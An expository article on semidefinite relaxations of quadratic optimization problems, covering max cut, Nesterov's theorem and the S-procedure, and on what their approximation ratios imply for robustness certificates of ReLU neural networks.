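# How far semidefinite relaxations can be from the true optimum, and what that says about neural network certificates

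## Quadratic problems, their semidefinite relaxations, and networks written as constraints

Semidefinite relaxation bounds the answer to an optimization problem that is too hard to solve exactly. It applies to problems built from quadratic functions, such as splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. It replaces the hard problem with a convex one, which a computer can solve in reasonable time and whose answer is never smaller than the true maximum but may be much larger. Theorems from the 1990s limit the excess for particular classes of problem. Those of Goemans and Williamson and of Nesterov give constant factors, and one by Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky gives a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

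The technique has a newer use in checking neural networks. An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Ruling this out for a given image requires, for each wrong class, an upper bound on how much its score can exceed the right class's score under any allowed alteration. If the bound is negative, no allowed alteration produces that mistake, and the bound is a certificate. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, computed such bounds by semidefinite relaxation for networks with several layers. A bound that is too loose certifies nothing, even when the network is safe, so the old theorems on how far a relaxation can be from the true optimum look relevant. But a network adds several constraints for every neuron, and it is not obvious that the theorems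 still apply.

### Quadratic problems and the lifted matrix

A quadratically constrained problem asks for the largest value of a quadratic function of n real numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), subject to quadratic inequalities or equalities. In its simplest form it reads

maximize xᵀAx subject to xᵀAᵢx ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

where A and the Aᵢ are symmetric matrices, the cᵢ are numbers, and xᵀAx is shorthand for the sum of all the terms Aⱼₖxⱼxₖ. OPT denotes the largest value. A problem of this shape is homogeneous: apart from the constants on the right, it has only second-degree terms. Linear terms fit in with a small trick, an extra coordinate whose value is fixed at 1, so that 3x₁ becomes 3 · 1 · x₁.

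A quadratic form is positive semidefinite if it is never negative, as with (x₁ − x₂)². It is indefinite if it takes both signs, as with x₁x₂, which is 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1). Minimizing a positive semidefinite form under positive semidefinite constraints of the kind above is a convex problem that standard methods solve. Maximizing such a form, or adding an indefinite constraint, generally makes the problem nonconvex. The general problem is NP-hard, and d'Aspremont and Boyd (2003) note in *Relaxations and Randomized Methods for Nonconvex QCQPs* that all known algorithms for it take time that grows exponentially with its size. The problem is hard because quadratic constraints can express any set of yes-or-no choices, using equations such as xⱼ² = 1, which allows only the values 1 and −1.

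The relaxation starts from the table of all products of the variables. Let X = xxᵀ, the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row j and column k is xⱼxₖ. Then xᵀAx is the sum of the terms AⱼₖXⱼₖ, for which the usual notation is ⟨A, X⟩, and this is linear in X. The objective and all the constraints become linear, and the whole difficulty now sits in the condition X = xxᵀ. A matrix has that form exactly when it is positive semidefinite (written X ⪰ 0) and has rank at most one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The first condition is convex. The second is not, since the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. Dropping the rank condition leaves

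maximize ⟨A, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m, and X ⪰ 0.

This is the semidefinite relaxation, and SDP denotes its optimal value. Every x that satisfies the original constraints gives a matrix xxᵀ that satisfies the relaxed ones with the same objective value. The relaxed problem therefore maximizes over a larger set, so SDP ≥ OPT. If an optimal X has rank one, the two values are equal.

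Any positive semidefinite X is also a table of inner products, meaning that there are vectors v₁, …, vₙ with Xⱼₖ = vⱼ · vₖ. Reading it this way makes hand calculation much easier. The relaxation replaces each number xⱼ with the vector vⱼ. When the problem has linear terms, an additional unit vector e represents the constant 1, and the value of xⱼ is the component of vⱼ along e. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) applied this reading to networks. In Zhang's terms, a relaxation is tight if and only if the vectors in every optimal solution lie along the line of e.

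### The dual and the S-procedure

An upper bound on OPT can also come from the constraints directly. Choose a number λᵢ ≥ 0 for each one. If x is feasible then every cᵢ − xᵀAᵢx is nonnegative, so

xᵀAx ≤ xᵀAx + Σ λᵢ(cᵢ − xᵀAᵢx) = Σ λᵢcᵢ − xᵀ(Σ λᵢAᵢ − A)x.

If the matrix Σ λᵢAᵢ − A is positive semidefinite, the last term can only lower the right-hand side, and OPT ≤ Σ λᵢcᵢ. If it is not, the right-hand side has no upper limit as x varies, and this choice of λ gives nothing. The best bound of this kind is therefore the answer to

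minimize Σ λᵢcᵢ subject to Σ λᵢAᵢ − A ⪰ 0 and λᵢ ≥ 0.

This is the Lagrangian dual, in which the multiplier for an equality constraint can have either sign. d'Aspremont and Boyd note that it is also the dual of the semidefinite relaxation, so its value equals SDP under a mild regularity condition.

Control theorists reached the same calculation by another road and call it the S-procedure: to prove that one quadratic inequality follows from others, add nonnegative multiples of the others until what remains is plainly nonnegative everywhere. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, trace its practical use to work by Lur'e and Postnikov in the 1940s. With a single constraint the method loses nothing, provided some point satisfies the constraint strictly (this is the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971). With several it can fail badly. Pólik and Terlaky take the inequalities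 u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, which together imply uv ≥ 1. A proof by the S-procedure would need nonnegative numbers a, b, c and d such that

uv − 1 − a(u² − 1) − b(v² − 1) − cu − dv

is nonnegative for all real u and v. Put u = t and v = −t, and the t² terms add up to −(1 + a + b)t², which overwhelms everything else as t grows. Replacing the 1 in uv ≥ 1 with some smaller constant does not help either. The true minimum of uv is 1, and the relaxation gives no lower bound at all.

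Networks can break the regularity condition. The usual version is strict feasibility, which requires that some matrix with only positive eigenvalues satisfy all the constraints. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, tested for it in networks with 20 neurons per layer, using a very high-precision solver. On small versions of the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the solver completed the test for 98 percent of the instances at eight layers, 18 percent at ten and none at sixteen. The results indicated that the problems were no longer strictly feasible from ten layers on. A feasible set of multipliers still proves a valid bound, since the derivation above never used strict feasibility, but the solver is less able to find good multipliers and to confirm that they are good.

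### Ratios and rounding

Two numbers measure how loose a relaxation is. The relaxation gap is the difference SDP − OPT on one problem. An approximation ratio is a proved upper limit on SDP/OPT over a class of problems, and it makes sense only where OPT is positive. Many papers print the reciprocal, the fraction of SDP that OPT is guaranteed to reach. With SDP in the numerator, ratios are at least 1, and a larger ratio means a weaker guarantee. Goemans and Williamson's 0.878 becomes 1.138, and Nesterov's 2/π becomes π/2, or about 1.571.

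Proofs of such ratios usually rely on rounding, which turns the matrix X that solves the relaxation into a vector x. d'Aspremont and Boyd describe the standard random method, which in the homogeneous case draws x from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance X. The average of xⱼxₖ is then Xⱼₖ, so the average of xᵀAx is SDP, and x satisfies every constraint on average. A single draw may violate some constraints and need repair. If the constraints are xⱼ² = 1, for instance, one keeps only the sign of each coordinate. Repair can lower the objective value. If one can prove that the repaired vector still achieves at least SDP/ρ on average, then at least one feasible vector does that well, so OPT is at least SDP/ρ and the approximation ratio is at most ρ.

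Rounding is useful even without a theorem, because the objective value of the vector it produces bounds OPT from the other side. d'Aspremont and Boyd tried it on a random least-squares problem with 100 variables, each restricted to 1 or −1, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations. The best vector they drew came within 2.6 percent of the relaxation's bound, so that bound was off by at most 2.6 percent.

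### A ReLU network as a quadratic problem

Most work on network certificates concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU neuron takes inputs x, forms a weighted sum wᵀx + b, and outputs z = max(0, wᵀx + b). This function has a kink and is not quadratic, but Raghunathan and colleagues used an exact description of it:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ wᵀx + b, z(z − wᵀx − b) = 0.

The equation leaves two candidates for z, namely 0 and wᵀx + b, and the two inequalities rule out the smaller. Nothing is lost or approximated at this stage. (The quadratic form in the equation is indefinite, a fact with large consequences for the theorems.)

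Quadratic constraints can also describe the allowed inputs. If each pixel xⱼ may lie anywhere between lⱼ and uⱼ, the inequality (xⱼ − lⱼ)(xⱼ − uⱼ) ≤ 0 describes that interval, because the product is positive only outside it. Multiplied out, it becomes xⱼ² ≤ (lⱼ + uⱼ)xⱼ − lⱼuⱼ, which bounds the matrix entry that replaces xⱼ² in the relaxation. Two linear inequalities would describe the same interval, but they would leave that entry with no upper bound.

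A multi-layer network combines the constraints of its layers, with the outputs of each layer as the inputs of the next. The objective is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. This gives a quadratically constrained problem, and its OPT is the largest value of this difference over all allowed inputs. The matrix in its relaxation has one row for the constant 1, one for each input coordinate and one for each hidden neuron.

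*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) starts from the S-procedure instead. It attaches multipliers to the constraints on the input and on each neuron, adds the property to be proved, and uses a solver to search for multipliers that make one large matrix inequality hold. If the solver finds them, the network has the property. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) shows that this method, known as DeepSDP, is the dual of a semidefinite relaxation of the kind just described. The same question about looseness therefore applies to both lines of work, though their bounds can differ when one includes constraints that the other leaves out.

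### Two neurons by hand

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate their relaxation with a network small enough to solve on paper. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1 (they use −ε and ε, which only rescales the answer), and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The task is to maximize z₁ + z₂. The sum is 2x₁ if both neurons are active, and x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ if only one is. Each of these is at most 2, so OPT = 2.

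In the relaxation, vectors in the plane can replace the numbers. The constant becomes e = (1, 0), x₁ becomes (1, 0), and x₂ becomes (0, 1). The two neurons become ((1 + √2)/2, 1/2) and ((1 + √2)/2, −1/2). The input constraints hold because both input vectors have length 1. The first neuron's equation requires the squared length of its vector to equal its inner product with (1, 1), the sum of the input vectors, and both are 1 + √2/2. The second neuron's equation holds by symmetry. Each neuron's component along e is about 1.207, which is greater than 0 and greater than its weighted sum's component of 1, so the linear inequalities also hold. The objective is 1 + √2, or about 2.414.

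No solution of the relaxation does better, and multipliers prove it. Write s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂. Then 1 + √2 − z₁ − z₂ is identically equal to the sum of these terms:

- ½(x₁ − 1)² + (1/√2)(z₁ − s₁/2 − 1/√2)² + (1/√2)(z₂ − s₂/2 − 1/√2)²
- (½ + √2/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − x₂²)
- (1/√2)z₁(s₁ − z₁) + (1/√2)z₂(s₂ − z₂)

The squares on the first line are nonnegative, the second line is nonnegative for all allowed inputs, and the third is zero for any ReLU network. So z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 1 + √2. Because this is an S-procedure proof, the same bound applies to the relaxation. SDP is exactly 1 + √2, the relaxation gap is about 0.414, and SDP/OPT is about 1.207.

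The excess comes from x₂. In the relaxed solution, the entry for x₂ is 0 and the entry for x₂² is 1, and no single number can satisfy both. The common linear-programming relaxation, which confines each neuron separately to a triangle around its graph, gives 3 on the same network. The semidefinite bound is tighter because it treats the two neurons jointly. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with network size. For one hidden layer of m neurons on d inputs, with random weights of 1 and −1, the linear bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. This result compares the two upper bounds but does not show how far either is from OPT.

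The semidefinite relaxation can exceed the true optimum even for a single neuron. Let z = max(0, x) with x between −5 and 1, so that the maximum of z is OPT = 1. For a given x, the relaxation allows z to reach (x + √(5 − 4x))/2, which is largest at x = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. The triangle relaxation gives exactly 1. Azuma and colleagues proved that the semidefinite relaxation of a single neuron is exact whenever the midpoint of the interval for its weighted sum is nonnegative, but the midpoint in this example is −2, so their result does not apply.

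### How many constraints a network brings

MNIST images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a classifier for them has 784 inputs. The deepest network that Raghunathan and colleagues certified had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, 350 in all. The table gives the number of constraints for that network and for one with 3,000 hidden neurons. It uses the encoding from Ueda and colleagues, which also restricts each hidden neuron's output to an interval computed beforehand by a method that takes less computation.

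| Constraint | Type | 350 hidden neurons | 3,000 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for each input | quadratic inequality | 784 | 784 |
| z ≥ 0 | linear inequality | 350 | 3,000 |
| z ≥ wᵀx + b | linear inequality | 350 | 3,000 |
| z(z − wᵀx − b) = 0 | quadratic equality | 350 | 3,000 |
| Interval for each hidden neuron | quadratic inequality | 350 | 3,000 |
| Total | | 2,184 | 12,784 |
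| Rows in the matrix X | | 1,135 | 3,785 |

If a theorem allows only inequalities, each equality must be written as two, which brings the larger network to 15,784 constraints. That network's matrix has about 7.2 million distinct entries. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, note that the number of unknowns grows with the square of the network's size and the standard interior-point solvers take time per step proportional to the cube of the number of rows. Even at the smaller scale, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor.

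A neuron does not need its quadratic equation if the interval for its weighted sum lies wholly above or below zero, because its output is then the weighted sum or 0, respectively. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, call such neurons determined and keep the quadratic equation only for the undecided ones. The number of undecided neurons depends on the network and on how large the allowed alterations are.

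Other researchers deliberately add redundant constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues include one for every pair of neurons, based on the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. For 3,000 neurons, this adds 4,498,500 constraints. They don't change OPT, because every real network already satisfies them, but they can shrink the set of matrices that the relaxation allows. The intervals for hidden neurons are also redundant in this sense, yet Raghunathan and colleagues found that without them the relaxation failed to certify more than 90 percent of the test images. However, Ueda and colleagues found that the upper limits of these intervals were among the constraints that did most to destroy strict feasibility in their deeper networks.

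For a fixed network, the number of constraints is a poor guide to how loose the bound is, because adding a valid constraint doesn't change OPT and can only lower SDP or leave it unchanged. Enlarging the network changes both OPT and SDP, because each new neuron adds a variable along with its four constraints. This leaves open whether the bound loosens as the network grows.

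## Goemans and Williamson: a constant ratio for maximum cut

Maximum cut is the graph-splitting problem mentioned earlier, with a weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 on each edge {i, j}: the edges between the two groups of vertices should have the largest possible total weight. If every weight is 1, this just counts the edges. Let xᵢ be 1 if vertex i goes into the first group and −1 if it goes into the second. The expression (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 equals 1 when i and j are in different groups and 0 when they are together, so the problem is

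maximize Σ wᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 subject to xᵢ² = 1 for i = 1, …, n,

where the sum runs over the edges. This is a quadratically constrained problem with one equality per vertex, and it is NP-hard.

Assigning each vertex to one of two groups by a coin flip separates the ends of any edge with probability 1/2, so the average cut has half of the total weight, which is at least half of the optimum. For nearly twenty years nobody proved a better constant. According to Princeton's lecture notes *Semidefinite Programming and Approximating the Maximum Cut*, every linear-programming relaxation that researchers tried had a worst-case ratio of 2, no better than the coin flips, and researchers later proved that no linear program of less than exponential size can improve on this. Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite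 Programming*, brought the ratio down to 1.138.

### Rounding with a random hyperplane

The semidefinite relaxation replaces each sign xᵢ with a unit vector vᵢ, so the constraint xᵢ² = 1 becomes vᵢ · vᵢ = 1. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle θᵢⱼ between them. An edge therefore contributes wᵢⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ)/2, which is 0 if its two vectors coincide, wᵢⱼ if they point in opposite directions, and in between otherwise. The relaxation maximizes the sum of these contributions, which favors large angles between the vectors of neighboring vertices.

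Goemans and Williamson turn the vectors back into signs in three steps:

1. Solve the relaxation to obtain v₁, …, vₙ.
2. Draw a direction r uniformly at random.
3. Set xᵢ = 1 if r · vᵢ ≥ 0, and xᵢ = −1 otherwise.

The hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to r divides the vectors into two groups, which are the two sides of the cut. If the coordinates of r are independent Gaussians, this is the random rounding described in the previous section.

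The proof needs the probability that the hyperplane separates two vectors at angle θ. Gärtner and Matoušek (2012), in *Approximation Algorithms and Semidefinite Programming*, calculate it in the plane containing the two vectors. Only the projection of r onto this plane affects the signs of their inner products with r, and the projection points in a uniformly random direction. The hyperplane therefore meets the plane in a line through the origin with a uniformly random orientation. The possible orientations cover an angle of π, and those that pass between the two vectors cover an angle of θ, so the probability is θ/π.

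Per unit of weight, the edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation and θ/π to the average cut. The table compares the two.

| Angle θ | Average cut, θ/π | Relaxation, (1 − cos θ)/2 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.250 | 1.333 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.879 |
| 144° | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

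The quotient is smallest where cos θ + θ sin θ = 1. The solution is θ ≈ 2.3311 radians, or about 133.6 degrees, and the quotient there is slightly more than 0.87856. Multiplying by the weights and adding up the edges gives

average cut = Σ wᵢⱼθᵢⱼ/π ≥ 0.87856 · Σ wᵢⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ)/2 = 0.87856 · SDP.

At least one cut does as well as the average, so OPT ≥ 0.87856 · SDP, and SDP/OPT is at most about 1.138.

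### What negative weights break

The last step multiplies an inequality by wᵢⱼ, which preserves its direction only if wᵢⱼ ≥ 0. For an edge of negative weight, the proof would need an upper bound on the quotient of θ/π and (1 − cos θ)/2 instead of a lower one. No upper bound exists, because at small angles the numerator shrinks in proportion to θ, while the denominator is about θ²/4.

With negative weights, the theorem can fail on just three vertices. Suppose the edge {1, 2} has weight 1 and the edges {1, 3} and {2, 3} have weight −1. Separating vertex 1 or vertex 2 from the others gives 1 − 1 = 0, separating vertex 3 gives −2, and keeping all three together gives 0, so OPT = 0. In the relaxation, v₃ can lie midway between v₁ and v₂, at 60 degrees from each, which gives 3/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4. This is the maximum, because expanding ‖v₁ + v₂ − v₃‖² ≥ 0 shows that the value is at most 1/4. Since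 SDP is positive and OPT is zero, no constant multiple of OPT can bound SDP from above.

Goemans and Williamson handle negative weights by measuring everything from W₋, the sum of the negative weights. Their inequality becomes

average cut − W₋ ≥ 0.87856 · (SDP − W₋).

A negative edge then adds to the objective when its two ends are on the same side. Rounding puts them on the same side with probability 1 − θ/π, which is at least 0.87856 times (1 + cos θ)/2. This is the earlier comparison with θ replaced by π − θ. In the example W₋ is −2, so the shifted values are 2 for the optimum and 9/4 for the relaxation. An ordinary triangle with three edges of weight 1 has the same values, and replacing x₃ with −x₃ turns one problem into the other. The gap between the relaxation and the optimum is 1/4 with or without the shift, but the ratio is 9/8 with it and infinite without it, because the ratio depends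 on the constant in the objective.

Nonnegative weights also make the objective a positive semidefinite form, since (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 equals (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4 when xᵢ and xⱼ are ±1. Nesterov's theorem applies to all such forms but gives a weaker ratio of π/2.

### The 5-cycle

Suppose five vertices form a ring and each edge has weight 1. To cut all five edges, the signs would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with an odd number of vertices. The signs 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 cut four, so OPT = 4.

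In the relaxation, the five vectors can lie in a plane, each turned 144 degrees from the one before. Five such turns make two full circles, so the last vector is also 144 degrees from the first. Each edge contributes (1 − cos 144°)/2 ≈ 0.9045, and the five edges total (25 + 5√5)/8, or about 4.5225.

Equal multipliers on the five constraints prove that no other vectors do better. Let c = −cos 144° ≈ 0.809. The form

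x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁ + c(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅²)

is positive semidefinite, with smallest eigenvalue 0. When every xᵢ² is 1, the five products therefore add up to at least −5c, and the objective is at most (5 + 5c)/2 ≈ 4.5225. This is an S-procedure proof, so it limits the relaxation as well. SDP is about 4.5225 and SDP/OPT about 1.131 (0.88445 as a reciprocal), less than 1 percent below the worst case that the theorem allows.

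Goemans and Williamson also proved a sharper bound for graphs where the relaxation's value is a large share of the total weight. If that share t is at least about 0.845, then OPT/SDP is at least arccos(1 − 2t)/(πt), which rises to 1 as t approaches 1. For the ring, t is 0.9045 and the bound is 0.88445. The ring's ratio equals this bound, so no graph with the same t has a worse ratio.

On the 5-cycle, each edge is cut with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so the average rounded cut has four edges. No cut has more than four, so practically every random hyperplane gives a maximum cut. Rounding does worse on the Petersen graph, which has ten vertices and fifteen edges. Its largest cut has 12 edges and its relaxation gives 12.5, only 4 percent more, but the average rounded cut has about 10.98 edges, or 0.8787 of the relaxation's value. A poor rounded cut is therefore weak evidence that the relaxation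 is loose. In 1995 Goemans and Williamson had examples in which rounding lost almost the full 12 percent, but the worst example they reported for the relaxation itself was the 5-cycle. They noted that the relaxation's worst-case ratio was not settled.

### Why the constant is exact

In 2002, Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman constructed a graph showing that no better analysis of this relaxation can improve the constant 0.87856. Its vertices are points spread densely over a sphere in a high-dimensional space, and an edge links two points when the angle between them is about 133.6 degrees, the worst angle in the table. The points can serve as the vectors, so the relaxation's value is at least about 0.845 of the number of edges. Feige and Schechtman proved that essentially no way of dividing the sphere cuts more edges than a division into two hemispheres, which cuts a fraction 133.6/180, or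 0.742. The ratio of the true optimum to the relaxation's value therefore approaches 0.87856.

Adding constraints to the relaxation doesn't necessarily improve it either. The usual candidates are the triangle inequalities,

(1 − vᵢ · vⱼ)/2 ≤ (1 − vᵢ · vₖ)/2 + (1 − vₖ · vⱼ)/2.

Every true cut satisfies the triangle inequalities, because if i and j are in different groups, k must be in a different group from one of them. Adding these inequalities can help a great deal on a particular graph. In the example with negative weights, just one lowers SDP from 1/4 to 0. There are three for every triple of vertices, or about 498 million for a graph with 1,000 vertices. But *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) constructs graphs with at most d edges at each vertex on which the relaxation is still loose with the triangle inequalities.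 As d grows, the relaxation's share of the edges tends to at least 0.845 and the largest cut's share to at most 0.742, so the worst-case ratio remains 1.138.

The guarantee improves slightly if each vertex has at most d edges. Buhai and colleagues adjust each vertex's rounding threshold according to its neighbors, and guarantee a cut of at least 0.87856 + Ω(1/(d log d)) times OPT. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can improve the ratio by much more than this, under assumptions that include the Unique Games Conjecture.

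### The Unique Games Conjecture, now a theorem

Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables, matching each value of one with exactly one value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, at least when the constraints link all the variables together, by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. Khot conjectured that the task becomes intractable when a few constraints may fail. Specifically, for any positive ε and δ, however small, there is some k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ.

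Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell proved that if this is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the maximum cut than Goemans and Williamson's. Their proof converts a puzzle into a graph, representing each variable by the set of all strings of k signs. The weight of the edge between two strings depends on the probability that one becomes the other when each sign flips independently with probability 0.845. Splitting the strings by the sign at one fixed position cuts 0.845 of the weight. Splitting them by their majority sign cuts only about 0.742 when k is large. The "majority is stablest" theorem shows that no split cuts noticeably more unless some single position has a large influence on it. A cut with clearly more than 0.742 of the weight therefore reveals influential positions, which translate back into good values for the puzzle's variables. The two fractions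 are the same as in the sphere graph, so their ratio is too.

The conjecture was open for more than twenty years. As late as October 2026, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gave 16/17, or about 0.941, as the smallest fraction that anyone had proved NP-hard to exceed, which left a wide gap between 0.878 and 0.941. On October 6 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, one of 372 results in the release according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof has a certificate in the proof checker Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of these results, states that the theorem gives an efficient reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to such puzzles. The release also contains a proof, which does not rely on the conjecture, that approximating maximum cut within any fixed factor better than Goemans and Williamson's constant is NP-hard,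 even on unweighted graphs.

So the optimality of 0.87856 now depends only on P ≠ NP, although most of the literature still states it as conditional on the conjecture. P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* described it as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

The hardness result applies to upper bounds as well as to cuts. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a cut containing about 0.845 of their edges from graphs with no cut containing more than about 0.742 of them. An efficient method that always produced a valid upper bound within a factor of, say, 1.13 of the true maximum could do this. Unless P = NP, no efficient relaxation has a better worst-case ratio for maximum cut than the one with a single constraint per vertex.

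### One constraint per vertex

The proof doesn't depend on the number of constraints, so the ratio is at most 1.138 even for a graph with a million vertices, which has a million constraints. One reason is that the objective is a sum over edges, and the probability θ/π that an edge is cut depends only on the two vectors at its ends. The other is that rounding always satisfies the constraints. Each constraint involves a single coordinate, so taking the sign of that coordinate satisfies it without affecting the others.

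Constraints that link coordinates don't always worsen the ratio. Goemans and Williamson got the same ratio for a version of the problem that forces some pairs of vertices into the same group and others into different groups. This can add an equation xᵢxⱼ = 1 or xᵢxⱼ = −1 for every pair, even though the quadratic form xᵢxⱼ is indefinite. In the relaxation, vᵢ · vⱼ = 1 makes the two unit vectors equal and vᵢ · vⱼ = −1 makes them opposite, so the signs given by a random hyperplane satisfy these equations with probability 1.

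Thousands of constraints therefore do not by themselves make a relaxation loose. ReLU networks are difficult because their equations z(z − wᵀx − b) = 0 tie each neuron's output to a weighted sum of many other variables. A vector drawn at random from the relaxed solution will usually violate these equations, and changing one coordinate to satisfy one neuron's equation can violate those of neurons in the next layer.

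## Nesterov and Grothendieck: constant ratios over the cube

Goemans and Williamson compared the relaxation with the rounded cut one edge at a time, which is why their proof needs nonnegative weights. Nesterov (1997), in *Semidefinite relaxation and nonconvex quadratic optimization*, compared whole matrices instead. The constant that comes out is worse, but it covers every positive semidefinite objective. The problem is

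maximize xᵀAx subject to xᵢ² ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, n,

where A is positive semidefinite. The feasible points form a cube with 2ⁿ corners. The objective is convex in each coordinate, so moving a coordinate to the better end of its interval never lowers the value, and some corner attains the maximum. The problem is therefore the same as maximizing over signs, xᵢ = ±1. Raising a diagonal entry of X to 1 never lowers the relaxation's value either, which leaves

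SDP = max ⟨A, X⟩ subject to Xᵢᵢ = 1 for i = 1, …, n, and X ⪰ 0.

By Nesterov's theorem, SDP is at most π/2 times OPT, however many variables there are and whatever signs the entries of A have.

### The proof

The argument below follows Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Nesterov's work. Let X be an optimal matrix of the relaxation. Draw a Gaussian vector ξ with mean zero and covariance X, and let xᵢ be the sign of ξᵢ. This is the random hyperplane again, so xᵢ and xⱼ differ with probability θ/π, where cos θ = Xᵢⱼ. The average of their product is

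1 − 2θ/π = (2/π)(π/2 − θ) = (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ.

Write arcsin[X] for the matrix that results from taking the arcsine of each entry of X separately. Adding up all the entries gives

average of xᵀAx = (2/π)⟨A, arcsin[X]⟩ = (2/π)⟨A, X⟩ + (2/π)⟨A, arcsin[X] − X⟩.

The first term on the right is (2/π) · SDP. The theorem follows if the second is not negative.

The arcsine has the power series

arcsin t = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + 5t⁷/112 + …,

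which converges whenever |t| ≤ 1 and has only positive coefficients. Subtracting X removes the first term, so arcsin[X] − X is a sum of entrywise odd powers of X with positive coefficients. Each of these powers is positive semidefinite by the Schur product theorem: multiplying two positive semidefinite matrices entry by entry gives another one. To see why, take two independent Gaussian vectors ξ and η with mean zero and the two matrices as covariances. The products ξᵢηᵢ have the entrywise product as their covariance matrix, and a covariance matrix is always positive semidefinite.

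So M = arcsin[X] − X is positive semidefinite. A is also positive semidefinite, so it is a sum of matrices aₖaₖᵀ. Then ⟨A, M⟩ is the sum of the numbers aₖᵀMaₖ, which are all nonnegative, so the average of xᵀAx is at least (2/π) · SDP. Some sign vector x gives a value of xᵀAx at least as large as the average, so OPT ≥ (2/π) · SDP.

Once the problem is over signs, the proof needs A to be semidefinite only in this last step, to discard ⟨A, M⟩. When A is indefinite, that term can be negative, because rounding does not shrink all entries of X equally. It multiplies an entry close to 0 by about 2/π and leaves an entry of 1 or −1 unchanged. If a relaxed solution gains from many small entries and loses on a few large ones, rounding removes more than a third of the gains but hardly any of the losses. For indefinite objectives over the cube, the worst ratio grows with the logarithm of n.

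Adding a multiple of the identity matrix makes any symmetric A positive semidefinite, and over signs this only adds a constant to the objective. This does not extend the theorem to indefinite objectives, because the constant enters both OPT and SDP and changes their ratio, as it did for cuts with negative weights. (Nesterov also has results that measure the error against the distance between the problem's maximum and minimum, which no added constant can change.)

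### 2/π, π/2 and π/2 − 1

The theorem gives three numbers that people often confuse, as Gasnikov and colleagues warn. Rounding reaches on average at least 2/π, or 63.66 percent, of the relaxation's value. The approximation ratio SDP/OPT is at most π/2, or about 1.571. The relaxation overestimates the optimum by at most π/2 − 1, or 57.08 percent of OPT. If a solver returns SDP = 100, the true optimum is at least 63.66, so the bound is too high by at most 36.34. If instead the true optimum is 100, the relaxation's value can be as high as 157.08, because the 57.08 percent is measured relative to OPT.

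The 2/π is also an average over random draws, so a single draw can do worse. Gasnikov and colleagues bound how often this happens. Since the rounded value always lies between 0 and SDP, a draw reaches at least (2/π − δ) · SDP with probability at least δ/(1 − 2/π + δ). For δ = 0.01, this probability is about 2.7 percent, and at least one of 170 independent draws reaches that value with probability above 99 percent.

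### Vectors on a semicircle

Gasnikov and colleagues give an example where the relaxation is visibly loose. Let u₁, …, uₙ be unit vectors in the plane at the angles 0, π/n, 2π/n and so on, up to just short of π, and let Aᵢⱼ = uᵢ · uⱼ. Then

xᵀAx = ‖x₁u₁ + … + xₙuₙ‖².

Each sign decides whether a vector points forward or backward, and we choose the signs to make the sum as long as possible. The best choice turns all the vectors to the same side of some line through the origin. Neighboring vectors are then separated by an angle of π/n, and their sum has length 1/sin(π/(2n)). So OPT = 1/sin²(π/(2n)), which is close to 4n²/π² when n is large.

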